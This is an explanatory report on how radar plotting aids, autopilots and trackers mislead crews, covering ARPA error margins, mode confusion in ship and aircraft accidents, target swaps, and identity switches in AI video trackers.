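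The third cause explains it much better. The yacht slowed gradually and swung as she lost steerage, so she was never in the steady motion on which the accuracy limits are based. She probably never stopped completely either, because she had momentum and a raised mainsail. At 25 knots, the ship took about four minutes to reach her, and the ARPA was allowed three minutes to settle after a manoeuvre ended. In four minutes, a yacht two cables clear of the ship's path could move into it at an average of only three knots.

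The master may have had even less time than that. He remembered ordering hand steering while the yacht was still well ahead, but the ship's course recorder suggests that the change came at about 10:57, when the investigators calculate that the ship reached the yacht. The master's account is also the main evidence of what the ARPA displayed, so the figure of two cables is only as reliable as his memory.

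### The skipper's estimate

The Wahkuna's radar could track ten targets and calculate the closest point of approach (CPA) for each, but nobody aboard knew how to use these functions. The skipper judged the ship's movement by eye from the screen while the yacht was slowing down. Slowing the yacht from 7.5 knots to a stop turns the track of the ship's echo by about 14 degrees, which shifts the passing point by 0.7 nautical miles when the ship is three nautical miles away. An observer who extended the echo's earlier track would have misjudged where the ship would pass.

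The skipper's estimate by eye was wrong by a mile and a half and the master's ARPA was wrong by only two cables (0.2 miles), yet their vessels still collided. The skipper needed to calculate the passing distance, and the master, who already had a calculated figure, needed to allow a wider margin for error.

The skipper also misunderstood the rules. He thought he was the "stand-on vessel", the one that holds its course, but in fog neither vessel has that role. The investigators thought a large turn to starboard would have taken him clear and shown the ship's crew what he was doing. If he had kept going, he would have passed ahead of the ship.

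### A figure without its error

IMO does not require an ARPA to show a margin of error beside any of its six figures for a target. The maker must describe the effects of tracking errors to the user, but only in general terms. Furuno, for example, states under the heading "Qualitative description of tracking error" that accuracy meets or exceeds IMO standards. An officer who wanted a figure for the error would have to look it up in the standard.

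Makers would struggle to print a single margin of error beside every CPA because, as Bole and Dineley explain in *Radar and ARPA Manual* (2016), the accuracy depends on the geometry of the encounter. Even so, a rough range would have shown the master the uncertainty in his reading. With a permitted error of seven cables, a displayed CPA of two cables to port could mean anything from nine cables to port to five cables to starboard. An officer who sees only "0.2" has no reminder that the other vessel may pass on the opposite side or collide with the officer's own.

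The Marine Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the master was over-confident in his ARPA and probably did not know its limits. It inferred this from the fact that he accepted a two-cable pass, and it also listed fatigue and lack of time as probable factors. He did not need to know the limits to follow the one-mile CPA in his orders, which leaves three cables to spare even when the plotter is wrong by seven.

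The best evidence that he treated the figures as more precise than they were is his response to the two contacts. He altered course for the first, which had a CPA of less than one cable, but held his course for the Wahkuna, whose CPA was two to three cables before she slowed, although his plotter could not reliably distinguish between those distances.

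## What happens when crews mistake the mode a system is in?

The master of the P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci knew what the figures on his plotter referred to, but he trusted them to be more accurate than they were. Other crews have had accurate figures and working controls and still got into trouble through mode confusion, which means acting as if equipment is in one mode when it is in another. A mode is a setting that changes what a control does or what a symbol means, as caps lock changes what the letter keys type.

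### From word processors to cockpits

Psychologists first described mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user pressed a key. The error was pressing a key that was right for one mode while the device was in another. Sarter and Woods (1993) argued in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, that this description was too narrow for airliners. The flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner from takeoff to landing, also changes modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. A pilot who misses such a change can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing.

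Sarter and Woods's main example is the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the automation holds the speed by pitching the nose down. Pilots could select it directly, but it also came on if they entered a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered previously. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot triggered the mode this second way, without realising how close he was to the old altitude. The crew noticed that the aircraft was in open descent ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

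The researchers also gave 20 airline pilots a simulated flight with many events that tested their understanding of the automation. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Only four of the 20 handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he had only been following standard procedure. A few pilots could describe the modes accurately afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. The results show that trained professionals readily make these errors, but not how often they make them in service, because the simulator reproduced only part of the pilots' job and the researchers had chosen events likely to cause trouble.

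Sarter and Woods blamed these mistakes on faulty mental models of how the modes work and on displays that make the current mode hard to see. A watchkeeper can be wrong about what a display is showing or what is controlling the ship.

### One line, two meanings

ARPA can show a target's vector as true, which gives the target's own course and speed, or relative, which gives its movement as seen from the ship carrying the radar.

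In the earlier collision example, own ship steers north at 12 knots, and a target six miles away on bearing 045° steers west at 12 knots. With vectors set to a length of six minutes and no tidal stream, the screen shows the following:

| | True vectors | Relative vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Target's vector | 270°, 1.2 miles long | 225°, 1.7 miles long |
| Own ship's vector | 000°, 1.2 miles long | none |
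| Vector of an anchored buoy | none | 180°, 1.2 miles long |
| Sign of a collision | the two ships' vectors, lengthened to 21 minutes, end at the same point | the target's vector points at own ship |

Suppose the officer has true vectors on the screen but thinks they are relative. The target's vector points due west and, if extended, passes 4.2 miles ahead of own ship. The officer reads this as a closest point of approach (CPA) of 4.2 miles, when the real CPA is zero. The opposite mistake is nearly as bad. An officer who takes the relative vector for a true one would think the target is steering south-west at 17 knots and calculate that it will pass 1.9 miles away.

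In other encounters, the same mistake causes a false alarm. With relative vectors, a buoy ahead looks like a ship coming the other way at 12 knots. The quickest way to check the mode is to look for own ship's vector, which disappears in relative mode because a ship does not move relative to itself.

The names of the settings make this harder. "True motion" and "relative motion" also describe whether the officer's own ship moves across the screen or stays at a fixed point. Rutkowski explains that this choice is separate from the choice of vectors, so a radar in true motion may show relative vectors. True vectors also change when the officer switches the speed input between speed over the ground and speed through the water.

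Every ARPA set must also offer a trial manoeuvre mode, which simulates a proposed change of course or speed. The officer can enter a time delay before the manoeuvre starts.

In the example, an immediate turn of 45 degrees to starboard would increase the CPA from zero to 2.3 miles. With relative vectors, the target's line swings from 225° to about 247°, clear of own ship. With true vectors, only own ship's line swings, because the other ship has not changed course. An officer who expects relative vectors could see the target's unchanged line and conclude that the turn had achieved nothing.

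### The Dover Strait, 15 May 2008

A cruise ship's officers misread a trial manoeuvre in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The Costa Atlantica, with 1,697 passengers, was heading north-east through the Dover Strait at night, in excellent visibility. To reach Harwich, it had to turn left across the lane used by ships heading south-west. The container ship MSC Serena was approaching in that lane, with the car carrier Grand Neptune less than three miles behind it.

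The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of a close-quarter situation* (2008) reconstructs what happened on the bridge. At 02:36 the second officer wanted to start the turn and pass ahead of both ships. This was his first ship as officer in charge of a watch, and he had never crossed the strait in that role. The master, who did not know these waters well either, sensibly told him to check with a trial manoeuvre first.

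The second officer ran the trial at 02:39 without entering a time delay. He and the master then read the figures at the bottom right of the screen, a CPA of 0.87 miles in 13.5 minutes for the MSC Serena, and mistook them for the result of the trial. They were live figures, which, as the insurer Steamship Mutual explains, applied to the ship's present course and speed, not to the proposed turn.

The master planned a gentle turn with a radius of three miles, as his company recommended for passengers' safety. At 16 knots, turning through 52 degrees on that radius takes about ten minutes. He reckoned that by the end of the turn the closest point of approach (CPA) would be much less than 0.87 miles, so he gave up on passing ahead of the MSC Serena and decided to pass close behind it and ahead of the Grand Neptune.

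The misread figure therefore made a good plan look too risky, and the master replaced it with a worse one. MAIB estimated that if the ship had turned at 02:36, it would have passed more than a mile ahead of the MSC Serena. There was also a gap of 6.7 miles further back in the line of traffic. The second officer ran two more trials at 02:43 and 02:44, again without a delay, and neither exposed the mistake.

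After entering the lane, the Costa Atlantica turned to port in steps of five or ten degrees, too gradually for anyone on the Grand Neptune to see what it was doing. At 02:54 the Grand Neptune was 2.46 miles away, and the cruise ship's radar showed that the two ships would pass 0.06 miles apart, or about 120 yards. The pilot on the Grand Neptune called the cruise ship by radio, heard no reply and began turning away. Two minutes later the second officer told him that they would pass at 0.4 miles, but the Grand Neptune's radar showed less than 0.2. At 02:57, with the ships just over a mile apart, the pilot ordered the wheel hard to starboard and turned his ship in a full circle, and the two ships passed a mile apart.

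MAIB calculated that the cruise ship's last turns would have let the ships pass about 0.95 miles apart if the Grand Neptune had held its course. Neither crew could have known this from its plotter while the ships were turning. But plotter lag caused confusion only in the last few minutes, when the ships were already close because of a decision the master had made 18 minutes earlier.

### The Royal Majesty

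The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About an hour after departure, the receiver's antenna cable separated, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, as designed. In this mode it estimated the ship's position from heading and speed alone.

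The autopilot kept following the track, but the positions it used no longer accounted for wind and current. At 22:25 the next evening the ship ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, ten miles east of Nantucket. The officers thought they were 17 miles away, in the traffic lane to Boston. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the crew failed to notice the mode change for more than 34 hours, though the times in the ship's automatic log suggest slightly over 33. The ship drifted 17 miles in that time, an average of half a knot. At the speed it was making on the last day, that would shift its track by about two degrees, which nobody could have felt from the way the ship handled.

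The receiver showed its mode. When it lost the satellites, it chirped like a wristwatch for one second, then displayed "SOL" (invalid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) until after the grounding. But the screen was only about three inches high and stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected it.

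All three watch officers knew what the letters meant and had seen them before. They plotted the ship's position every hour from the receiver's coordinates, so between them they must have read its small screen about 30 times. Yet each testified that he had not seen the letters this time. The NTSB concluded that they copied down the coordinates without paying attention to anything else on the display.

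The crew were relying on an alarm in the autopilot, which had usually sounded when the satellite signal failed on earlier voyages. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. On this voyage the receiver was also doing dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed log, so the two positions were essentially identical and would have stayed so however far the ship drifted.

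Software could have detected the switch to dead reckoning, but the two manufacturers had made different assumptions about how a receiver would signal it. Raytheon's receiver marked its dead-reckoning positions as invalid in the data it sent out. STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to check for that mark, because it expected a receiver without satellite signals to send blanks or stop transmitting. The central console looked the same before and after the switch.

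In the last four hours the crew had many chances to find the error by other means. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar roughly when and where he expected the one that marked the entrance to the Boston lanes. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the one he expected. Glare kept him from seeing it by eye, and he did not tell the master this. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, did not find the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights and finally blue and white water dead ahead, and he did not act on any of these reports.

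Loran-C, a second positioning system that uses radio stations on land, gave the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The depth alarm gave no warning because it was still on its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting of three metres, it might have sounded 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

### The John S. McCain

The crew of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain had a few minutes, rather than 33 hours, to notice its mistake. At 05:24 on 21 August 2017, the destroyer collided with the tanker Alnic MC while overtaking it in the Singapore Strait. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports ten deaths and 48 injuries.

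The bridge team had decided to move control of the engines from one bridge station to another while the ship was in heavy traffic, and they accidentally moved the steering as well. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* explains that the steering went to the lee helm, the station that normally handles the engines. The helmsman found that his wheel no longer worked and believed the ship had lost its steering, but steering was available throughout from another station.

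NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* traces the accidental transfer to a second mode, "backup manual", in which the crew were running the steering. This mode removed a safeguard against unintended transfers by allowing "unilateral" ones, in which one station could take the steering without the other's agreement.

The crew's attempts to regain control then contributed to the collision. The throttles for the port and starboard propellers no longer matched, which pushed the ship off course. Sailors in the emergency steering compartment at the stern briefly put the rudder to port. This and the helmsman's inability to hold the course turned the destroyer into the tanker's path.

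The crew controlled the steering and engines from touch screens. The NTSB found that the design of these screens made the crew's errors more likely, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. It also found that the written instructions on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations.

### The Manawanui

On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand navy ship Manawanui was surveying uncharted water off the south coast of Samoa with 75 people aboard. It had two azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel to push the ship in any direction. The officer reverses the ship by turning them to face the other way. The crew had been switching between autopilot for the straight survey lines and hand control for the turns.

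The New Zealand Defence Force published a Court of Inquiry's reconstruction from the ship's voyage recorder, which gives the following times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:25 | Ship in hand control, turning to 340°, towards the reef |
| 18:13:08 | Ship in autopilot, holding 340° |
| 18:14:47 | Officer orders a turn to starboard, but the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:53 | Officer orders a sharper angle and raises power to about 75% |
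| 18:16:43 | Officer orders the thrusters astern at 80% power |
| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%, with the thrusters still driving the ship ahead |
| 18:17:59 | Ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Crew disengage the autopilot and regain control |

The ship was making about six knots when the officer tried to turn. The recorded figures suggest that the autopilot was holding the direction of the thrusters while the officer's orders for more power still took effect. Ordering full astern therefore sped the ship up towards the reef. "It's on full astern and it's not stopping," he told his supervisor a minute before the ship struck. An alarm from the electronic chart had been sounding since 18:15:20, but nobody on the recording mentions it.

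The Chief of Navy said in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) that the crew had not realised the ship was still in autopilot. They thought something had broken, but the court found no evidence of any loss of power or steering. They had some reason to suspect a fault, since a thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand by a day, and the officer and his supervisor had been discussing breakdown drills a minute before the failed turn.

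No one asked whether to take the ship out of "auto" until nearly 13 minutes after the failed turn. The ship had been aground for most of that time. Everyone got off safely, and the ship sank the next day.

The crew of the Manawanui thought the ship's thrusters had failed, but the autopilot was still on. The correct first response to a thruster failure was to take the ship into hand control, which would also have switched off the autopilot. The crew could have followed that drill without working out what was actually wrong.

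### The Québec ferry

Thirteen days later, the ferry Radisson hit a wharf at Québec because a change of mode failed. The Maritime Executive's *Failed Control Transfer Caused Ferry to Hit Dock, Injuring Two* summarises the Canadian Transportation Safety Board's report of September 2026. The ferry was built in 1954, and chains used to link the control levers at its three bridge stations so that they moved together. After the owner replaced the engine in 2022, the levers were electronic and independent. To take control at a different station, an officer now had to set its lever to roughly match the one at the previous station.

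On 18 October 2024, about a minute after leaving the dock, the master began transferring control from the starboard station to the port station. He walked across the bridge, believing he had control at the port station. The lights showing which station had control were small and hard to see in sunlight, and no sound confirmed a transfer or warned that one had failed.

The ferry kept going at about ten knots, as he wanted, so for roughly three minutes he had no reason to doubt the transfer. He discovered the problem when he tried to slow down and the engine did not respond. The wharf was about 250 metres ahead, less than a minute away at that speed. The bridge team could not get control from the other two stations either, and the ferry struck the wharf at 6.3 knots. Four passengers and a crew member were hurt.

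### What gave the mode away?

| Ship | Who changed the mode | What the crew could see of it | How long the crew were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Nobody; the receiver switched when its cable parted | Small letters in the chart room | About 33 hours |
| John S. McCain | The bridge team, by accident | Touch screens that NTSB criticised | A few minutes |
| Manawanui | The bridge team, as a routine step | Thrusters that did not follow orders | About 13 minutes |
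| Radisson | Nobody; the master's transfer failed | Small lights, hard to see in sunlight | About 3 minutes |

A mistake about the mode stays hidden as long as the ship would behave the same way in either mode. The Manawanui would have held 340° for those first 99 seconds in hand control too, and the Radisson would have crossed the river at the same speed whichever lever was in control. The mistake became apparent when someone gave an order that had no effect in the active mode. On the Royal Majesty, nobody had reason to give such an order, because the crew wanted the ship to follow its track and every display showed it doing so.

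Crews therefore often discover mode confusion when an officer orders a turn or a change of speed to avoid something ahead and the controls fail to respond. Sarter and Woods found the same pattern among pilots, whose difficulties came mostly in unusual situations that left little time to act, such as an aborted takeoff.

The officers on the destroyer and the survey ship saw within seconds that their orders were having no effect, but both crews thought the equipment had failed and did not realize they had mistaken its mode. Steering that has failed feels the same to the person at the wheel as steering that is controlled from another station. The crews' responses made things worse because the equipment was still working. If the Manawanui's thrusters really had failed, ordering full power would probably have done no harm.

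### Crew, training or design?

Investigators have divided the blame differently each time. In the Royal Majesty case, NTSB named four probable causes: the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. In the John S. McCain case, NTSB gave the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the US Navy, which had led to poor training and procedures. It treated design as a secondary factor that made the errors more likely. The headline of Riviera's trade press report, *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, therefore goes further than NTSB's findings, though the report does say that the Navy decided to replace its touch-screen throttles with mechanical ones.

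The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking* (2025) found that the direct cause was a series of human errors. It also lists 12 contributing factors, including training, supervision and haste. The supervisor on the bridge had not finished the courses on the thrusters, and neither the supervisor nor the commanding officer held the required endorsement for that ship. The officer giving the orders did hold his endorsement, which suggests that more certificates alone would not have been enough.

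Researchers who study human error object to this way of ranking causes. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, describes a mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine, which requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same action in different modes. *Perspectives on Human Error* adds that people tend to stop searching for causes once they have found an individual to blame.

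The Royal Majesty case has evidence for both sides. Three officers missed the same letters on the same screen over nine watches. One person's carelessness cannot explain that, and a loud alarm would probably have ended the error within the first hour or so. But the display does not explain why, on the final watch, one officer ignored his lookouts and told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not.

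The Costa Atlantica provides the strongest case for training, because neither officer knew how the trial function worked. The company then required all its watchkeepers to be familiar with their bridge equipment. In the simulator study, pilots with more experience of automated cockpits also managed the modes better. But the Royal Majesty's officers already knew what "DR" meant, so they needed a reason to look for it rather than more training in its meaning.

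The evidence on the Radisson points to the owner more than the master. Transfers had already failed in the spring of 2024, and one of those failures had also ended with the ferry striking a dock. Crews had asked the owner for clearer instructions and a third person on the bridge, but by October it had provided neither. Investigators also found no record that it had trained anyone specifically on the new controls.

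## How does tracking data get attached to the wrong ship?

An officer can have the display in the right mode and read every figure correctly, yet the figures may belong to another ship. Sometimes the computer causes this by attaching one ship's echoes to another ship's track, an error known as a target swap. In the accident reports, though, the mix-up was usually the officer's.

### How a tracker chooses an echo

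A radar echo carries no name. Each time the antenna comes round, an ARPA has to decide which of the new echoes belongs to which target. Engineers call this step data association. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) describes a common procedure, in this case for tracking cars. The computer predicts and corrects each target's position in much the same way as the alpha-beta filter described earlier. Between those two steps, it has to choose an echo:

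1. It searches a small area around the predicted position, called a gate, and ignores everything outside it.
2. It pairs tracks with echoes, starting with the closest pair, and uses each echo only once.
3. If the gate is empty, it carries the track forward on the prediction alone, and deletes the track after too many misses.

"Closest" usually allows for the sensor's errors. In the simplest case the computer scores each echo as

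d² = (range difference / typical range error)² + (sideways difference / typical sideways error)²

and takes the lowest score. Suppose the typical errors at six miles are 20 metres in range and 100 metres sideways. An echo 100 metres to one side of the prediction scores 1, and an echo 40 metres beyond it scores 4. The computer takes the first, although it is more than twice as far away.

A target that turns sharply can leave a small gate, but enlarging the gate lets in echoes from nearby targets. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) describes a robot boat on the Charles River that used a distance limit of 25 metres. Its designers would raise this limit in waters with faster traffic.

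### Two vessels 100 metres apart

Suppose own ship is at anchor, so relative and true motion are the same. Its ARPA is tracking a fishing boat heading east at 10 knots. The boat stops dead to let a coaster heading north at 12 knots cross 100 metres ahead of it. The officer has not set the ARPA to track the coaster. The tracker uses the same filter as in the earlier example of a yacht that stops, with three seconds between scans, a gate of 150 metres and perfect echoes. For simplicity, it measures closeness in plain metres.

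Because the computed speed lags, the predicted position runs on ahead of the boat, towards the coaster's path.

| Seconds after the boat stops | Prediction to boat's echo | Prediction to coaster's echo | Echo taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 55 m | 87 m | Boat |
| 21 | 57 m | 70 m | Boat |
| 24 | 59 m | 55 m | Coaster |
| 27 | 80 m | 23 m | Coaster |
| 30 | 97 m | 11 m | Coaster |

At 24 seconds, the computer picks the wrong echo because the coaster's is four metres closer than the boat's to the predicted position. It corrects its estimate towards the coaster, which makes the coaster's echo fit even better on the next scan. Less than half a minute later, the boat's echo is outside the gate and the tracker can no longer recover it. Meanwhile, the vector changes gradually from the boat's motion to the coaster's.

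| Time since the first wrong echo | Displayed course | Displayed speed |
|---|---|---|
| Last scan before the swap | 090° | 8.1 knots |
| 30 seconds | 068° | 7.2 knots |
| 1 minute | 027° | 7.9 knots |
| 2 minutes | 004° | 11.0 knots |

For more than a minute, the vector doesn't match the motion of any real vessel. The fishing boat is stopped and appears as an echo with no vector, but to the officer, the vector looks like the boat turning to port and going on its way.

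If the officer had also been tracking the coaster, this swap would not have happened, because the radar would have first assigned the coaster's echo to the coaster's own track, which would have fitted it almost exactly. The tracks of two ships can still swap if one ship hides the other or their echoes merge. Echoes can merge when two ships lie side by side within the width of the radar beam.

More elaborate methods reduce the risk. The review *Radar networks* (2020) describes "global" matching, which looks for the best overall set of pairs instead of taking the closest pair first. Another method, multiple hypothesis tracking, keeps several possible pairings open until later scans make one more likely. But no method can tell two ships apart if their echoes and movements look alike.

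### What the ARPA standards require

IMCO mentioned target swap in its 1979 standard without defining it. IMO added a definition in 1995, saying that target swap occurs when the radar data for a tracked target become "incorrectly associated with another tracked target or a non-tracked radar echo". This definition covers the coaster in the example, which nobody was tracking.

Both standards, in almost the same words, require an ARPA to keep tracking a target that is clearly visible on five of ten consecutive scans, provided that the target is not subject to a swap. They also say that designers should minimise the possibility of swaps, but neither sets a maximum rate or a test for them. The accuracy limits are based on four test encounters with only one target each, so these encounters cannot produce a swap between ships.

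Neither standard requires a warning when a swap happens, and it is hard to see how a maker could provide a reliable one, because the computer that failed to tell the echoes apart would also have to detect the mistake. An ARPA must warn of a lost target, but after a swap the track still has a strong echo. The set must also be able to show at least four past positions of each target. In the example, these would show a bend, which an officer could easily mistake for a real turn.

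Radar manufacturers leave users to deal with this problem. Furuno warns in its manual that when two tracked targets come near each other, the radar may swap them or lose one. If it loses one, the officer may have to select that target again after the two separate.

### Has a software swap caused a collision?

No published accident report appears to establish that a target swap by the software was a cause of a collision. The nearest case is the collision between the bulk carrier Lancelot and the fishing vessel Jenabar off New South Wales at 04:27 on 21 August 2003. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau examined it in *Independent investigation into the collision involving the Maltese registered bulk carrier Lancelot* (2004).

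The Lancelot was heading south-south-west at 12.5 knots on a clear night when it met four fishing vessels. At about 04:10 the mate checked them on the ARPA (automatic radar plotting aid). It showed the second vessel, the Jenabar, on a course between 016° and 025° and due to pass more than a mile and a half to starboard. At about 04:23 the ARPA showed the Jenabar heading 050°, on a collision course. The mate thought the Jenabar had turned, but it had been steering 050° on autopilot, and investigators found no evidence of a significant course change in the previous hour.

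A shift of 25 to 30 degrees in the vector of a vessel on a steady course could be a sign of a swap, though the ATSB did not suggest one. It found that the ARPA was taking its speed from GPS instead of the log, but a reconstruction showed that this would account for only three to six degrees. It also considered that the mate might have misremembered the figures, or that the Jenabar, a 17-metre fibreglass boat in a moderate sea, might have given too weak an echo for accurate tracking until it was close.

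A swap with another fishing vessel is unlikely. The nearest was more than a mile from the Jenabar, much too far for an ordinary gate. The group was also following its leader, so the neighbouring vessels' vectors should have looked much like the Jenabar's. The tracker might have picked up echoes from waves instead of the boat's weak echo, which would count as a swap under the 1995 definition, but there is no evidence for that either.

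The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that software swaps are harmless. On the Lancelot, investigators had to rely on the mate's memory of what the ARPA displayed. A swap that ended when the officer selected the target again would probably not appear in a report. Compass bearings would have shown the danger whatever caused the false vector, but the mate did not take any. The ATSB said over-reliance on the ARPA contributed to the collision.

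### The right data and the wrong ship

Officers make association errors too. MPA, Singapore's maritime authority, describes a collision in the Singapore Strait without naming the ships. Vessel A had left an anchorage and needed to cross the westbound lane to join the eastbound one. The traffic service on shore advised it to wait until Vessel B, in the westbound lane, had passed, so A's master planned to cross behind B.

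Vessel B then slowed to adjust its arrival time at the pilot station, and Vessel C overtook it on the port side. When C came clear of B, the bridge team on A apparently took C for the ship they were waiting for. They turned to starboard to pass behind C and collided with B.

This mix-up resembles the tracker's error in the worked example. In both cases the vessel being followed slowed down, and another appeared roughly where it should have been. MPA infers the mix-up from the ships' movements and does not describe what A's displays showed. The bridge team needed a check on which ship they were looking at, not a better tracker. The second officer might have made that check but had left the bridge to escort the pilot to the ladder. Nobody was keeping a dedicated lookout, and Vessel B's team was not monitoring A either.

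An officer can also match a light to the wrong echo. In the Nautical Institute's *Collision with fishing vessel*, a tanker's lookout reported a red light slightly to port at 04:41 and again at 04:56. The officer had one radar on the 12-mile range and saw no nearby echo on that bearing. He saw an echo more than nine miles away on a similar bearing and assumed that the light came from there. The light came from a nearby fishing vessel, which the tanker later hit. The ship's data recorder showed that the tanker's other radar had been picking up the fishing vessel quite clearly.

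The officer accepted the first plausible match, although a second report of the same light 15 minutes later gave him a reason to look again. A bearing alone cannot show which vessel a light belongs to, because vessels at very different ranges can be on the same bearing. In this case, checking the other radar would have been enough to identify the vessel.

Radio conversations create the same problem because a call doesn't show which radar echo is the speaker's ship. An officer who calls "the ship on my port bow" may get an answer from a ship that is on somebody else's port bow. If the two officers then agree to pass port to port, each expects a manoeuvre from a ship that wasn't part of the conversation. Confusion over the radio also affected the King Arthur before its collision with the ANL Wyong. The Swedish Club reports many collisions in which officers had exchanged information with the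 wrong vessel, though it gives no figure. It advises officers not to arrange a passing by radio at all.

### The track number aboard USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which had about 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the climbing airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

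*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account from the US Navy's history office, attributes the report that the aircraft was diving to a reused track number. Computers on the American ships gave each aircraft a track number and shared it. The captain knew the approaching aircraft as 4474, but the computer had since matched it to a track from the frigate Sides, numbered 4131, and had given 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, the answer was that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

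The official inquiry leaves open whether this is right. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) confirms from the ship's data tapes that the airliner climbed continuously and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. But the senior officers who reviewed the inquiry did not blame the track number. General George Crist thought stress had led a crewman to perceive the attack he expected. Admiral William Crowe wrote that investigators could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the data.

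Cox's version explains how someone could have read a real descent from a working display. Stress better explains why the same crewman kept calling out a falling altitude when his own screen should have shown it rising. Both could have happened. *The Vicennes incident* uses the inquiry's data to examine how much the mix-up of track numbers could have contributed.

The inquiry provides firmer evidence of another association error. Military and civilian aircraft carry transponders that reply with different codes, and a crewman on the Vincennes picked up a military code and attributed it to the airliner. His equipment detected replies from a chosen distance, which he had to adjust by hand to follow a moving aircraft. He had set it to the distance of the airport at Bandar Abbas when the flight took off and left it there as the airliner flew away, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft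 on the ground.

The reviewers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crowe thought the crew would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the military code, and he doubted that the false altitude decided the outcome. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The captain had less than a minute to make his final decision, so he could hardly have checked which aircraft each report was about.

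### The ground radar at Vancouver

Controllers who know that a display mixes up its labels may stop trusting it even when it is right. At Vancouver airport in 2004, the ground radar often showed false targets and failed to show real ones, and it sometimes swapped the labels of two aircraft that passed close together. Controllers used it only as a secondary aid, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A04P0397*.

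Before dawn on 29 October, a controller told an airliner, Jazz 8191, to line up behind a small aircraft waiting at the start of the runway. He thought the airliner was there too, but it was on a taxiway further along. The radar showed a target on that taxiway, but because of the radar's record, he assumed the target was false and cleared the small aircraft for takeoff. The airliner's crew had become uneasy and turned to look back along the runway. They saw landing lights coming towards them and stopped, and the small aircraft lifted off as it passed them.

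The target had no label to swap that morning, because departing crews normally switched on their transponders only when cleared for takeoff. The controller also had other reasons for his mistake. The taxiway had been closed during his last night shifts, and the handwritten "2" in "L2" on the airliner's paper strip was partly hidden.

It was reasonable for the controller to distrust the radar, but he did not check the target another way, such as by using binoculars, calling the aircraft or asking the colleague at the next desk. Checking a false target would have taken him a few seconds. The TSB listed the radar's erroneous displays as a risk because controllers had to do extra work to verify traffic by other means.

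### Identity switches in AI tracking

AI systems that follow people and vehicles through video face the same association problem. They compare appearance as well as position, which helps them tell crossing objects apart unless the objects look alike. Researchers call the resulting error an identity switch, which *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) defines as the tracker giving a different identity number to the same real object.

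An identity switch is broader than a target swap. If a pedestrian walks behind a van and comes out with a new number, the tracker has made an identity switch, losing the pedestrian's history without giving them anyone else's data. That loss also matters if the software uses past movement to predict the next step.

To measure these errors, researchers label every object in a set of videos and compare the tracker's numbers with the labels, frame by frame. A widely used overall score is

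MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / labelled appearances

An appearance is one object in one frame. Twenty people in view for 1,000 frames make 20,000 appearances, so ten identity switches lower the score by only 0.05 percentage points. Because a tracker can score well overall and still regularly mistake one person for another, researchers also report the switches separately.

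Switches remain common on standard tests. *PlugTrack* (2025) gives totals for two trackers before and after adding a method that blends two ways of predicting movement:

| Test videos | TrackSSM, before and after | DiffMOT, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DanceTrack | 1,961 → 1,861 | 1,970 → 1,839 |
| MOT17 | 3,531 → 3,153 | 2,583 → 2,361 |
| MOT20 | 2,015 → 1,526 | 1,665 → 1,549 |

The method helped in every case, by 5% to 24%. The totals also depend on how many objects appear in the videos and for how long, so they are not error rates and cannot show which set of videos is harder.

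Better detection alone would not remove the problem. In *Mask What Matters* (2026), researchers gave the software the correct box around every object in a large collection of driving videos, so that it only had to link the boxes from frame to frame. The five versions still made between 9,018 and 10,550 identity switches. The test was meant to compare how well the models recognise an object they have already seen, so the figures do not measure how often a complete driverless car makes this error.

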